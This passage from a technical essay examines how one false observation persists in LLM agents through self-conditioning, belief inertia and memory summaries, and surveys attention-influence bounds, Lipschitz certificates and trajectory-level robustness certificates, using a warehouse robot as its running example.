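The error of 10 had not faded at all, although differences in internal state fade roughly as a power law when the later text is fixed. Each new answer contained a fresh copy of the error, so the model never had to look back more than one step to find it. Recency bias, which should help an agent forget an old false reading, helps to preserve an error that the agent keeps rewriting. The original corrupted answer was still in the context, so the experiment doesn't strictly isolate consequences. But a model that adds one to the last count would carry the error forward even without it. (The task asked for a running count, so carrying the number forward was also the natural thing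 to do.)

One correction may not be enough to keep an agent's count right. In another experiment, Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, and the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without any tampering. After the first error, the model received a single message with the correct count. Of the 14 runs with enough steps left to judge recovery, five never recovered, one recovered briefly, four recovered for at least five steps and then relapsed, and four stayed correct to the end. When the correct count preceded every message, no run went wrong. In both experiments the correct count came from outside the model, and a deployed agent may have no such source.

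Past errors can also make new ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They wrote histories in which a chosen fraction of the earlier answers was wrong, then tested the model at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. By this standard, a count that stays 10 too high contains no new errors, so the experiment measures something different from Serval's.

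With an error-free history, the largest models without reasoning, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the fraction of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, but they were no less affected by the errors in it.

Qwen3 models with reasoning on showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing old reasoning from the context may have weakened the influence of earlier turns. The reasoning at turn 100 didn't refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation. The result may not carry over to the robot, because an agent that needs its history can't avoid errors by ignoring it.

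Self-conditioning would let the number of errors grow even as the original error becomes a smaller share of the history. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a new error rises by 0.3 times the fraction of earlier turns that were wrong. One wrong answer at turn 10 then leads, on average, to about one more by turn 100, counting errors caused by other errors. By then, the original answer's share of the history has fallen from 1/10 to 1/100.

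Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on three benchmarks and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of them resembled self-conditioning. The controlled experiment fixed the whole history, so it measured the combined effect of many errors in that history. In the agents' free runs, the effect of having an error in the history is mixed with the error's other consequences, and the researchers note that judging which steps were wrong is partly subjective.

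More recent work finds similar harm when the wrong answer is to the question the model is answering. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested ten models on ten kinds of task, with a wrong solution either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier replies. For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performance fell by 38 per cent in mathematics and 40 per cent in coding. In the tests of repetition, which used small models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, performance fell by at least another 14 per cent as the number of mistakes rose from one to five.

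Gemini 2.5 Pro could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning in these tests, so the protection that Sinha and colleagues found may not be general. In the running-total task, each turn brings a new word to which old answers are mostly irrelevant, whereas in Nam and colleagues' tests the old answer competes directly with the right one. A false reading about the aisle is more like the second case if the robot still has to decide whether to enter that aisle. Models trained on conversations with planted errors did 43 to 60 per cent better in bad contexts than models given the same reinforcement learning without planted errors.

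### When later observations contradict the error

The robot will usually get a correct reading soon after the false one. Whether the correct reading cancels the error depends on how the model weighs new evidence against what its history implies. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a household simulation with only text observations. They collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored a new observation, such as a knife on the table when the agent was looking for a knife.

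To find out what the model took to be true, they added a yes-or-no question $q$ to the history $h$ and compared the logits $\ell$ of the two answers:

$$\beta(h,q) = \bigl[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h,q)\bigr] - \bigl[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing,q)\bigr] .$$

The second bracket removes any preference for "yes" or "no" that the question produces without a history. Before the agent acted, the value was near zero, so the model favoured neither answer. After the action but before its result, the model strongly favoured the wrong answer, and the result changed this only slightly. Adding a correct description of the situation to the history switched the model to the right answer, and the agents completed more tasks.

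The paper calls this failure to update "belief inertia". The wrong belief came from the model's expectation of what its action would do, so the experiment doesn't directly test a false observation. It also can't show how common the problem is, because it included only cases where the agent had already ignored the evidence. Asking DeepSeek V3.2 to state what it expected, compare that with the observation and rewrite its belief raised its success by 0.7 to 3.1 points over a standard agent prompt.

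Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about the same simulator. They reconstructed the world state implied by an agent's behaviour at each step and compared it with the simulator's true state. Agents quickly stopped acting on wrong states, although they often stopped acting on correct ones too. These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues if most wrong beliefs are short-lived and Wang's team picked out the persistent ones.

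In other tasks, Song and Cai found that agents could keep taking valid actions after their picture of the task had become wrong. The gap between the validity of the actions and the accuracy of the implied state was largest at intermediate conclusions in GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants. Validity was higher there by 0.857, where both are scored from 0 to 1. A program that checks each action separately would miss much of the damage. The agents ran freely, so these results mix all three routes.

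New evidence can correct an error only if the agent collects it. If the robot wrongly reads the aisle as clear, it drives in and soon meets the pallet. If it wrongly reads the aisle as blocked, it may take another route and never see the aisle again. The second error might do less damage at first but last much longer.

*Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that had to find a company from several clues. On its fifth turn it settled on Coca-Cola, when the right answer was Bumble Bee Seafoods. This mistake led it to the wrong city, and then to the wrong band. The agent spent more than thirty turns searching for a song that didn't exist and gave up on turn 47. This could happen even if every search result was true, because the agent's questions followed from its original mistake.

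### Errors in a written memory

Many agents on long tasks don't keep their full history. They carry a written summary from step to step and discard the rest. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, describe the update as

$$p_t = f_\theta(g,\,p_{t-1},\,a_{t-1},\,o_t) ,$$

where $p_t$ is the new summary, $g$ the current subtask, $a_{t-1}$ the last action and $o_t$ the new observation. The model chooses its action from the subtask, the new observation and the summary. An observation from ten steps ago is no longer in the input, so neither direct attention nor relay can carry it. Whatever influence it still has must come through the summary or through changes in the world.

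Choi and colleagues tracked two false entries in one run. The summary placed the agent in the bathroom and listed an unknown substance in a metal pot, while the observation showed the kitchen and an empty pot. The next summary corrected the location but kept the substance. That entry remained through several more observations of an empty pot, then became vague and finally disappeared without being corrected. A later summary gave the wrong location again, although the agent was still in the kitchen.

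The researchers chose this run after seeing the results, so it shows what can happen but not how often. It suggests that an error need not decay smoothly, since one false entry persisted and then vanished, while another vanished and came back. A certificate or a test that checks the summary only once after an error could miss an entry that comes back later.

They also trained models to be less sensitive to changes in the incoming summary, which raised success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 92.5 to 94.8 per cent. They didn't measure whether false entries disappeared sooner. The training may also cause true entries to be lost, since the summary alone doesn't show which entries are false.

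Whether an agent can repair its memory depends on what else it has kept. Zhu and colleagues' agent records plans and facts in a separate memory. When its conversation gets too long, the agent can clear everything except the question and that memory. The researchers altered memory entries by hand in GAIA runs that had otherwise succeeded. When they changed the plan right after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false plan to the end. When they changed a fact several steps after the agent had established it, the agent often noticed, because the search results supporting the true version were still in the conversation. When they changed a fact the agent had established before clearing its conversation, the agent never recovered.

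They report no rates, but the pattern makes sense because a reset also removes the evidence that contradicts a false entry. In another of Sinha and colleagues' results, models that saw only the most recent turns kept their accuracy for longer. That does not necessarily conflict with this explanation, because their score ignored errors in the previous total and the task needed nothing older than that total. A short history protects an agent from errors in the part it discards but makes errors in the part it keeps harder to correct.

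Errors can even pass from one task to the next. Some agents draw general rules from finished tasks and store them for later use. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a bad rule could survive its own deletion: it shapes the agent's behaviour on a new task, the record of that task enters the memory, and the agent derives the same bad rule from the record. They compared agents that stored such rules with agents that wrote fresh guidance for each task and then threw it away. On two benchmarks and with two models, the agents that discarded their guidance did better every time:

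| Model | Benchmark | Success with discarded guidance | Success with stored guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Stored rules could do harm for other reasons, such as a poor fit with the new task. So far, the only evidence that errors carry over through the records is a statistical association between old and new rules. Both kinds of agent also kept the records of their past tasks, so errors could still carry over after the guidance was discarded.

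### Misleading text at different positions

Tests that place misleading text at different points in an agent's input usually report only how often the text succeeds. In one code-review test from 2026, the success rate rose from 0.53 with the text at the front to 0.87 with it at the end, as recency bias would predict. Results differ between models, so this isn't a general rule.

Position in such a test also differs from lag in a running agent. The model hasn't yet acted on misleading text at the front of a single input, but the robot may have been acting for hundreds of steps on a false reading at the front of its history. A low success rate at the front is therefore weak evidence of how much harm an old error does in a long run.

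### Which routes the experiments measure

The experiments differ mainly in what the researchers kept fixed after the error:

| Experiment | What followed the error | Routes included | What remains unseparated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, tool results | Replayed actions and true results | Direct attention and relay | The two from each other |
| Sinha and colleagues, running totals | A fixed history with many errors | Direct attention and relay | The effect of one error and its lag |
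| Nam and colleagues, wrong solutions | A fixed conversation | Direct attention and relay | Memory of the error and deference to the user |
| Serval, altered count | The model's own answers | All three | The original error and its later copies |
| Song and Cai, implied states | A free run | All three | Each from the others |
| Choi and colleagues, written summary | A free run with old observations removed | Consequences | The summary's effect and changes in the world |
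| Zhu and colleagues, altered facts after a reset | A free run without the earlier conversation | Consequences of the lost evidence | The false entry and the actions it caused |

Wang and colleagues' belief probes don't fit in the table, because their agents had received no false observation.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of direct attention, and none follows a single false sensor reading through a control task with and without replay. The longest-lasting errors all occurred where the agent could record the error again or act on it. Once an old observation is removed from the window, the model can no longer access it, but the robot may already be in the wrong aisle and have a history of correct readings taken there.

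## Upper bounds on the influence of one past token

A false reading can have little effect in a typical run and still determine the agent's action in another. Ruling this out requires an upper bound that holds for every allowed reading and history. The few exact bounds depend on how the program stores the agent's history. Most bounds from the mathematics of attention are too large to rule anything out at the lengths agents use.

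### Why an average profile is not a bound

Suppose that a head reads 1,000 tokens with equal logits, so that each gets a weight of 0.001. If the content of one token raises its logit by 7, its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^{7}}{e^{7}+999} = 0.52 ,$$

and a rise of 10 gives it 0.96. The token's position and the length of the context are the same in all three cases. A rise of 7 isn't unusual either, given the logit gaps of 17 to 18 that Xiang measured in a trained Pythia model.

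Such a case barely changes an average over many texts. If a token has a weight of 0.001 in 999 texts and a weight of 1 in one more, its average is about 0.002. The average does limit how often large weights can occur, since a weight that averages 0.001 can exceed 0.5 in at most one text in 500. But this limit holds only for texts like those in the sample. A broken sensor may produce readings that the sample never contained, and an attacker can search for the rare texts where the weight is large.

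### Where influence is exactly zero

The tightest upper bound on a past token's influence is zero, and where it applies, it holds for any weights, content or size of error. For example, if an agent processes only its last K observations from scratch at each step, a false reading stops affecting its output after K steps.

*B'MOJO* (Zancato, Seshadri et al., 2024) describes a windowed attention layer as a register that holds the last N keys and values. Each new token pushes out the oldest pair, so each pair is gone from the register after N more tokens.

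This is true of a single layer, but in a stack of layers with cached keys and values, relay carries old content further. With a window of $w$ tokens, each layer adds up to $w-1$ positions, so a token can affect outputs up to

$$L(w-1)$$

positions later in a network of $L$ layers. For 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, that is about 131,000 positions. Suppose the robot's model had six layers and a cached window of 90 tokens. The false reading could then influence decisions for 534 tokens, or 178 time steps, instead of 30.

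Influence at the far end of this range is normally negligible. Only one path covers the full distance, and it would carry a share of about $10^{-116}$ if every layer spread its attention evenly over the window. But the share can be close to 1 if the content leads every layer to attend to the most distant token in the window, so an upper bound has to allow for this case.

A single global layer removes the limit because it can attend directly to any earlier position. Hybrids with global layers, such as Kimi K3, therefore have no distance beyond which a token's influence must be zero. Layers that keep a running memory have no such distance either. To guarantee even a minimum rate of forgetting in these layers, the designer would have to cap their retention factors at a value below 1.

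Zancato and colleagues' own design makes exact forgetting even harder. It keeps tokens that its running memory predicted badly and passes them to the attention module long after they have left the recent window. This helps a model recall rare facts, but the rule would also tend to select a false report of a clear aisle among readings that show a pallet.

### Path bounds and the missing softmax term

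Where influence can't be zero, one can try to limit it with the path bound that Barbero and colleagues used to explain attention sinks. For an earlier token $i$ and a later position $j$, it reads

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C_{\max}^{L} \sum_{i \to k_1 \to \dots \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i} .$$

The left side measures how fast the final state at $j$ changes with the embedding of token $i$. $C_{\max}$ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any layer, meaning the largest factor by which any layer can magnify a change. Each $\bar\alpha$ adds up the attention weights between two positions across all $H$ heads, plus $1/H$ if the positions are the same.

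As stated, the formula is not a sound certificate. Barbero and colleagues say that they do not differentiate through the softmax, which makes the result easier to interpret but treats the attention weights as fixed numbers. For one head and an earlier token $j$, the full derivative of the output $z_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_{ij} W_V + \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j - z_i)\,\frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial x_j} ,$$

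where $x_j$ is the token's state, $W_V$ the value matrix and $s_{ij}$ the logit. The path bound has only the first term. The second describes how a change in the token's key moves attention towards its value or away from it.

In the earlier example with tokens A and B, a disturbance that changes only A's key changes the output by A's weight times the difference between A's value and the output. This is $0.9 \times (0.01 - 0.109)$, or about −0.09, per unit change in A's logit. If we treated the attention weights as fixed, the same disturbance would appear to have no effect.

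For very small changes, a larger constant fixes the bound as long as the states stay bounded, because the missing term is also proportional to $\alpha_{ij}$. A token's effect on its own query isn't proportional to its weight, so it needs another constant. A larger constant doesn't fix the bound for large errors, because the formula uses weights from the uncorrupted history. In the example with 1,000 equal tokens, the formula would use a weight of 0.001 for a token that has a weight of 0.96 after the corruption. A certificate must use the largest weight that any allowed reading could produce.

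The sum over paths can also be enormous. Each row of summed weights adds up to slightly more than $H$, so in a network with 32 layers and 32 heads, the path sums for all input tokens total about $10^{48}$. Unless $C_{\max}$ is small enough to compensate, the bound is too large to usefully limit one token's influence.

### The decay that ALiBi guarantees

ALiBi's distance penalty doesn't depend on content, which makes a worst-case weight easy to calculate. Suppose that the content part of the logits always lies within a range of width $\Delta$, and that every layer uses the slope $m$. A position's penalty for attending to itself is zero, so its own term sets a floor for the denominator of the softmax. It follows that

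$$\alpha_{ij} \le e^{\Delta}\, e^{-m(i-j)} ,$$

whatever the tokens contain. A chain of $L$ hops that goes back $x$ positions in total therefore has a weight of at most $e^{L\Delta}e^{-mx}$. The number of ways to divide $x$ positions among $L$ hops is $\binom{x+L-1}{L-1}$, so all the chains together carry a share of at most

$$e^{L\Delta}\binom{x+L-1}{L-1}\,e^{-mx} .$$

This limit still holds when a residual path is mixed in, as in attention rollout. At large distances the last factor dominates, and the share falls exponentially. This is a stronger conclusion than an average profile could support, but the constant in front, $e^{L\Delta}$, is about $10^{104}$ with 24 layers and a content range of 10.

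A share can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is informative only at distances where it drops below 1. For 24 layers, these are roughly the distances at which that happens:

| Range of content logits | Slope 1/2 in every layer | Slope 1/256 in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| 10 | 680 tokens | 117,000 tokens |
| 17 | 1,030 tokens | 162,000 tokens |

The top row is close to Xiang's measurements of an untrained Pythia model, and the bottom row is close to those of the trained model's early layers. Pythia uses RoPE, so these measurements are only a rough guide to an ALiBi model. Real ALiBi models include heads with slopes as low as 1/256, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for them.

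The bound is too large to be useful for the robot's window. At a distance of 87 tokens, with slope 1/2 and a content range of 10, it is about $10^{109}$. This is larger than at distance zero because, over short distances, the number of chains grows faster than the penalty reduces their weight.

The calculation also covers only influence through values. Including keys and queries makes each layer's factor larger, but the exponential decay remains because the omitted softmax term is proportional to the same attention weight. This extension requires that states stay bounded for every allowed input and that normalisation and feed-forward layers magnify a change only by a limited factor. RoPE has no penalty that grows with distance, so the same argument gives no decay with distance.

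### What a Lipschitz constant certifies

Lipschitz bounds cover everything at once. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz bound $K$ if

$$\|f(X) - f(X')\| \le K\,\|X - X'\|$$

for all allowed inputs $X$ and $X'$, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest such $K$. The inequality holds for large changes as well as tiny ones, and for effects through keys, queries and values alike. It ignores position, though. The same $K$ applies to an error in the newest token, an error in the oldest one and an error spread over the whole history.

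A known bound yields a certificate after a single run of the model, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain. If the preferred action has the score $F_1$ and the runner-up has $F_2$, no error smaller than

$$r = \frac{F_1 - F_2}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

can change the choice, with all lengths measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. The factor $\sqrt2$ is there because an error can lower one score while raising the other. If the robot's preferred action leads by 2 and $K$ is 10, then $r$ is 0.14. Whether that is enough depends on how far apart the readings for "pallet" and "clear" lie in the same units.

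The certificate guarantees that the robot's choice is stable, but the choice may still be wrong. If the robot has already misjudged the aisle for some other reason, a large $r$ only means that small errors won't change that choice.

### How sensitive one attention layer can be

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves this with an argument that works even when tokens are single numbers. Suppose the context is $t$, $-t$ and 0, with 0 as the newest token, and each logit is the product of two tokens. The newest token gives all three the same weight, so its output is their average, 0. If the newest token moves slightly above zero, attention shifts towards $t$, and the output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the tokens plus one third. This rate is 67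 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$.

An old token can cause equally large changes when vectors have several coordinates. Suppose a query has length $R$ and attends equally to two tokens with values $R$ and $-R$. Moving the first token's key by a small amount $\delta$ along the query changes the output by $R^2\delta/(2\sqrt d)$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the key. This rate of change again grows with the square of the inputs' size.

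Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the softmax output changes by at most half as much as the logits, in any of the usual norms, and that 1/2 is the smallest constant for which this holds. Much of the earlier work had assumed a constant of 1. But a logit is the dot product of a query and a key, so the same small change in a key has a larger effect on the logit when the query has a larger norm.

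In most transformers, normalisation layers limit the size of what enters attention, so *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) studies inputs of bounded size. It shows that the Lipschitz constant for $n$ tokens is at most a multiple of $\sqrt n$, with or without a causal mask, and that this growth can occur at ordinary lengths. For extremely long inputs, a different bound is tighter. It doesn't depend on $n$ but grows exponentially with the square of the tokens' size, and it can't be improved much either.

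Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant of BERT and GPT-2, which is the largest magnification of very small changes around a given input. For text extracts, it grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, but for inputs constructed to make the networks as sensitive as possible, it grew as $\sqrt n$. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply the constant by about 3 for text and by 10 for the constructed inputs. A certificate based on the text measurements would therefore underestimate the worst case by a factor that grows with $n$.

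Much of the $\sqrt n$ comes from counting all the outputs together. If 900 positions give their full attention to one token, moving its value by 1 moves each output by 1, and the combined change has length $\sqrt{900} = 30$. An agent reads its next action from only one position, and for a single output position the constant of one attention layer doesn't grow with $n$. This may not hold for deeper networks, because later layers can gather the changes from other positions into that one output.

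One can also bound the effect of a single token among $n$ with an explicit constant. *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (2026) treats the context as a distribution of tokens and bounds how much the attention output changes when the distribution shifts. If one token moves by $\delta$, the average token moves by only $\delta/n$. With a fixed query, logits between $-B$ and $B$, and value and output matrices of norm 1, the output then changes by at most

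$$e^{4B}\,(1+B)\,\frac{\delta}{n} .$$

This bound shrinks as $1/n$, the usual dilution rate, for one layer with the softmax included. For $B = 5$ the constant is about $3 \times 10^9$, so the bound falls below $\delta$ only when the context has billions of tokens.

Earlier bounds used only the sizes of weights and inputs. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, also take into account how the head divides its attention. For one head, with the attention matrix $P$ and the combined query-key matrix $A$, the largest magnification of a tiny change in the input $X$ is at most

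$$\|W_V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|M(P_i)\|\right), \qquad M(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top} .$$

The last factor depends mainly on the two largest weights in a row, $p_1$ and $p_2$, because $\|M(p)\| \le p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$. It is small when attention is spread evenly or is almost entirely on one token, and it peaks at one half when attention is split equally between two tokens. In a large image model, this estimate of the softmax factor was off by 3.5 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the best earlier estimate.

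Yudin and colleagues point out that highly concentrated attention, such as attention to a sink, makes the layer less sensitive. But their bound holds only near the input where it is calculated. In the example with 1,000 equal tokens, the softmax factor starts at about 0.001, rises to 0.25 when the false token's logit has increased by 7, and falls to 0.04 when the increase reaches 10. Checking only the original history, or only the two ends, would miss the sensitive region in between. A certificate therefore requires the maximum of the bound over every history that the error could produce.

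### Training whole networks with a bound

The simplest bound for a deep network multiplies together the constants that limit how much each layer can magnify a change. The usual residual connection makes this bound larger, because adding a layer's output to the old state can double a change even if the layer itself doesn't magnify it, and 24 doublings give a factor of almost 17 million.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the product small throughout training. They replaced the residual sum with a weighted average, $\frac{N-1}{N}x + \frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x)$ for a network of $N$ layers. They also divided the attention logits by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, removed layer normalisation, and brought the norm of each weight matrix back below a chosen limit after every training step. They used these constraints to bound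 the size of each layer's activations, and then the factor by which the layer could magnify a change.

On a small collection of Shakespeare text, this worked well. A model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted the text with 60 per cent accuracy, and its loss was lower than that of a standard baseline (1.29 against 1.47), though the baseline may not have been well tuned. On internet text, with 145 million parameters, accuracy depended heavily on how large a bound they allowed:

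| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

The model that matched the baseline also needed four times as much training text. With a bound of $10^{264}$ and a gap of 10 between the top two scores, the certified radius would be about $10^{-263}$, far smaller than any sensor could measure.

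The jump from 10 to $10^{110}$ comes from compounding. When all weight norms are at most 1, activations can't grow and each layer's factor stays small. When the norms exceed 1, activations can grow from layer to layer in the worst case. Attention is more sensitive to larger inputs, so every later layer also gets a larger factor.

The true constant may be much smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the $10^{264}$ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, and Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from its worst case. That seems likely, but activation size doesn't measure sensitivity, and a batch of ordinary text doesn't include the worst input. We can infer almost nothing from the $10^{264}$ bound about how sensitive the model is.

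Even the Lipschitz bound of 10 helps only against small disturbances, such as slight sensor noise, and not against a completely different reading. The researchers limited each embedding to a root-mean-square length of 1, so replacing one token with another can move its embedding by up to 2, and the bound then permits the scores to change by up to 20. But the activations in this model never exceed 1 and the final layer scales them by 8, so if the output matrix obeys the same weight limit, no two sets of scores can differ by more than 16 anyway.

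A small constant also certifies little if the top score's lead is small, because the certificate depends on the ratio of the lead to the constant. Dividing all the scores by 10 divides both by 10, so the certificate stays the same. Still, training with a bound can make networks more robust in practice. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers without attention, both with about 45 per cent accuracy but with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. As attacks grew stronger, the accuracy of the classifier with the smaller bound fell more slowly.

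### Attention designed for small constants

Kim and colleagues instead changed attention itself, replacing the dot product of query and key with the negative squared distance between them and computing both with the same matrix. Their version has a finite Lipschitz constant even for unbounded inputs. Their bound on it is the product of the weight norms and a factor that depends on length. If a change is measured by its largest coordinate, this factor is about 10 for 90 tokens, 18 for 1,000 and 42 for a million. In the Euclidean norm, it grows as $\sqrt n \log n$.

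LipsFormer, a transformer from 2023, compares queries and keys by the angle between them. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), it also replaces layer normalisation, the residual connections and the usual starting weights. Nair's improved bound for this kind of attention still contains a term that grows with $n^2$, which is a million for 1,000 tokens. LipsFormer also doesn't limit its weights during training. In Newhouse and colleagues' comparison, it reached 30.1 per cent accuracy with a bound of $10^{130}$.

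Several results from 2026 remove the dependence on length:

- *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) bounds Sinkhorn attention, which rescales the weights so that every token both gives and receives a total of 1. Apart from the value matrices, the constant is $1 + 2Be^{4B}$, where $B$ reflects how large the attention scores can get. That is 110 for $B = 1$ and about 5 billion for $B = 5$. The same work covers gated attention, where the gate adds a further term because it also reacts to the input.
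- Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, construct an attention layer that never magnifies a change in the query, however long the context is.
- Furuya and colleagues also mention an anonymous 2026 submission, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, which derives a layer with constant 1 from a similar construction.

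Sinkhorn attention doesn't work with a causal mask. The first position can attend only to itself, so the first token receives its full total of 1 from that position and no later position can attend to it. The same then applies to the second token, and so on, until every position attends only to itself. An agent that rereads a fixed window could do without the mask, but it would have to recompute the window at each step.

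Furuya and colleagues' guarantee covers changes to the query, but an old false reading is part of the context. The robot's query comes from its newest position, while the reading from step 20 belongs to the context. For changes in the context, they prove only that some finite constant exists, without giving its value. They also note that the permitted step size in each layer depends on quantities that are hard to estimate in practice. Their main theorem shows that such networks can approximate any single-number output that obeys the same limits on sensitivity to the query and context. The architecture therefore adds no restriction beyond those limits, but it can't help if the task needs a more sensitive function.

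The largest certified models avoid attention. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz certification to image models with billions of parameters and improves on earlier certified accuracy on four standard datasets, including ImageNet. As Brau and colleagues describe it, each of its mixing layers rotates the channels, shifts the result by a fixed pattern and rotates it back, which preserves the size of any change. Attention is useful to an agent because it can search a long history for the one reading about the aisle, and a fixed shift can't do that. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz attention better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

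The task also limits what any design can certify. Suppose the reading from step 20 is the robot's only information about the aisle, and the robot should stop if the reading shows a pallet and drive on otherwise. If the two possible readings are a distance of 1 apart, the certified radii around them can add up to at most 1, because the action has to change somewhere between them. No certificate can therefore rule out the robot mistaking one reading for the other. To guard against that, the robot would need a second source of information, such as another sensor or a later look at the same aisle.

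## From bounds on influence to certificates for whole trajectories

A certificate for the whole run needs two bounds. One limits how much the false reading can change the action at each lag, and the other limits how far those changes propagate through the environment. A bound on the change in one action isn't enough, because the reading is an input to many actions and each changed action alters the situation in which the robot takes the next one.

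### A scalar example

Let one number describe the robot's state, such as its distance from the planned path. Let $e_n$ be the gap between the corrupted run and the uncorrupted one, $n$ steps after the false reading arrives. Suppose that the changed action at lag $k$ moves the state by at most $b_k$, and that each step multiplies an existing gap by at most $\rho$. Then

$$e_n \le \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \rho^{\,n-1-k}\, b_k .$$

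Now let the false reading be wrong by $\delta$, and let it shift each of the next 10 actions by at most $0.1\delta$. With $\rho = 0.9$, the gap after those actions is at most

$$0.1\delta\,(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^9) = 0.65\,\delta .$$

After that, the gap shrinks by a tenth at every step, so it takes about 22 more steps to fall tenfold. If the reading arrives at step 20, the gap peaks at step 30, when the reading stops affecting the actions directly, and falls to a tenth of its peak around step 52. The gaps over all steps add up to at most $10\delta$, and 59 per cent of that total arises after the direct effect ends. If a gap of 1 lowers the robot's reward by at most $c$ per step, the whole error lowers its total reward by at most $10c\delta$.

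The result depends heavily on $\rho$. The table gives the largest possible gap as a multiple of $\delta$:

| Factor per step | After the 10 shifted actions | 22 steps later | 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.064 | 0.00002 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 1.26 | 3.7 | 165 |
| 1.1 | 1.59 | 13 | 22,000 |

At a factor of 1, the robot never returns to its old path, and the lost reward grows with the length of the run. Above 1, the bound grows exponentially. A real warehouse has walls, so the true gap eventually stops growing, but by then the bound no longer excludes any possible gap. A tighter bound on the action changes would only delay this. Halving every $b_k$ halves the bound on the gap, which at a factor of 1.1 delays its growth by about seven steps.

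The factor of 0.9 in the example is a simplification. Once the robot is off its path, its later readings are accurate but differ from those in the uncorrupted run, and the policy reacts to them. The example includes this reaction in the factor, but a policy that reads its history reacts to each new reading over several steps, as it did to the false one.

A bound on the policy alone isn't enough to prove that the gap shrinks. Suppose the gap would grow by a factor of 1.1 per step if the policy didn't react, and the policy steers back by 0.2 times the gap. The gap is then multiplied by 0.9 at each step. But a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 limits only the size of the reaction, not its direction, so a proof based on it has to allow for a policy that steers the wrong way, which makes the factor 1.3. A useful proof has to treat the policy and the environment as one system.

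How late the policy reacts matters too. If it steers back by 0.2 times the gap from one step earlier, the gap still dies out, and in the long run it is multiplied by about 0.87 each step. If it responds to the gap from ten steps earlier, the robot overshoots and swings back and forth more and more widely. A policy that gives most of its weight to the oldest readings in its window could behave like this even when every reading is correct.

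A choice such as "stop" or "drive on" either stays the same or changes completely. If a proof shows that the choice stays the same at every lag, there is no changed action whose effects the environment could carry forward, so the second bound is unnecessary.

### Bounding the action through attention

Bound propagation can prove that no permitted error changes the network's choice. Working layer by layer, a program computes lower and upper limits for every number inside the network that hold for all permitted inputs. If the final lower limit on the preferred action's lead is above zero, the choice cannot change. Unlike a single Lipschitz constant, these limits account for where the error occurs and what the surrounding history contains.

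Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first such method for transformers. Earlier methods handled networks in which each step was a weighted sum or a function of one variable. Attention also multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, since both the query and the key may depend on the corrupted token. The method replaces each product with a flat surface above it and another below. For $x$ between $l_x$ and $u_x$ and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$,

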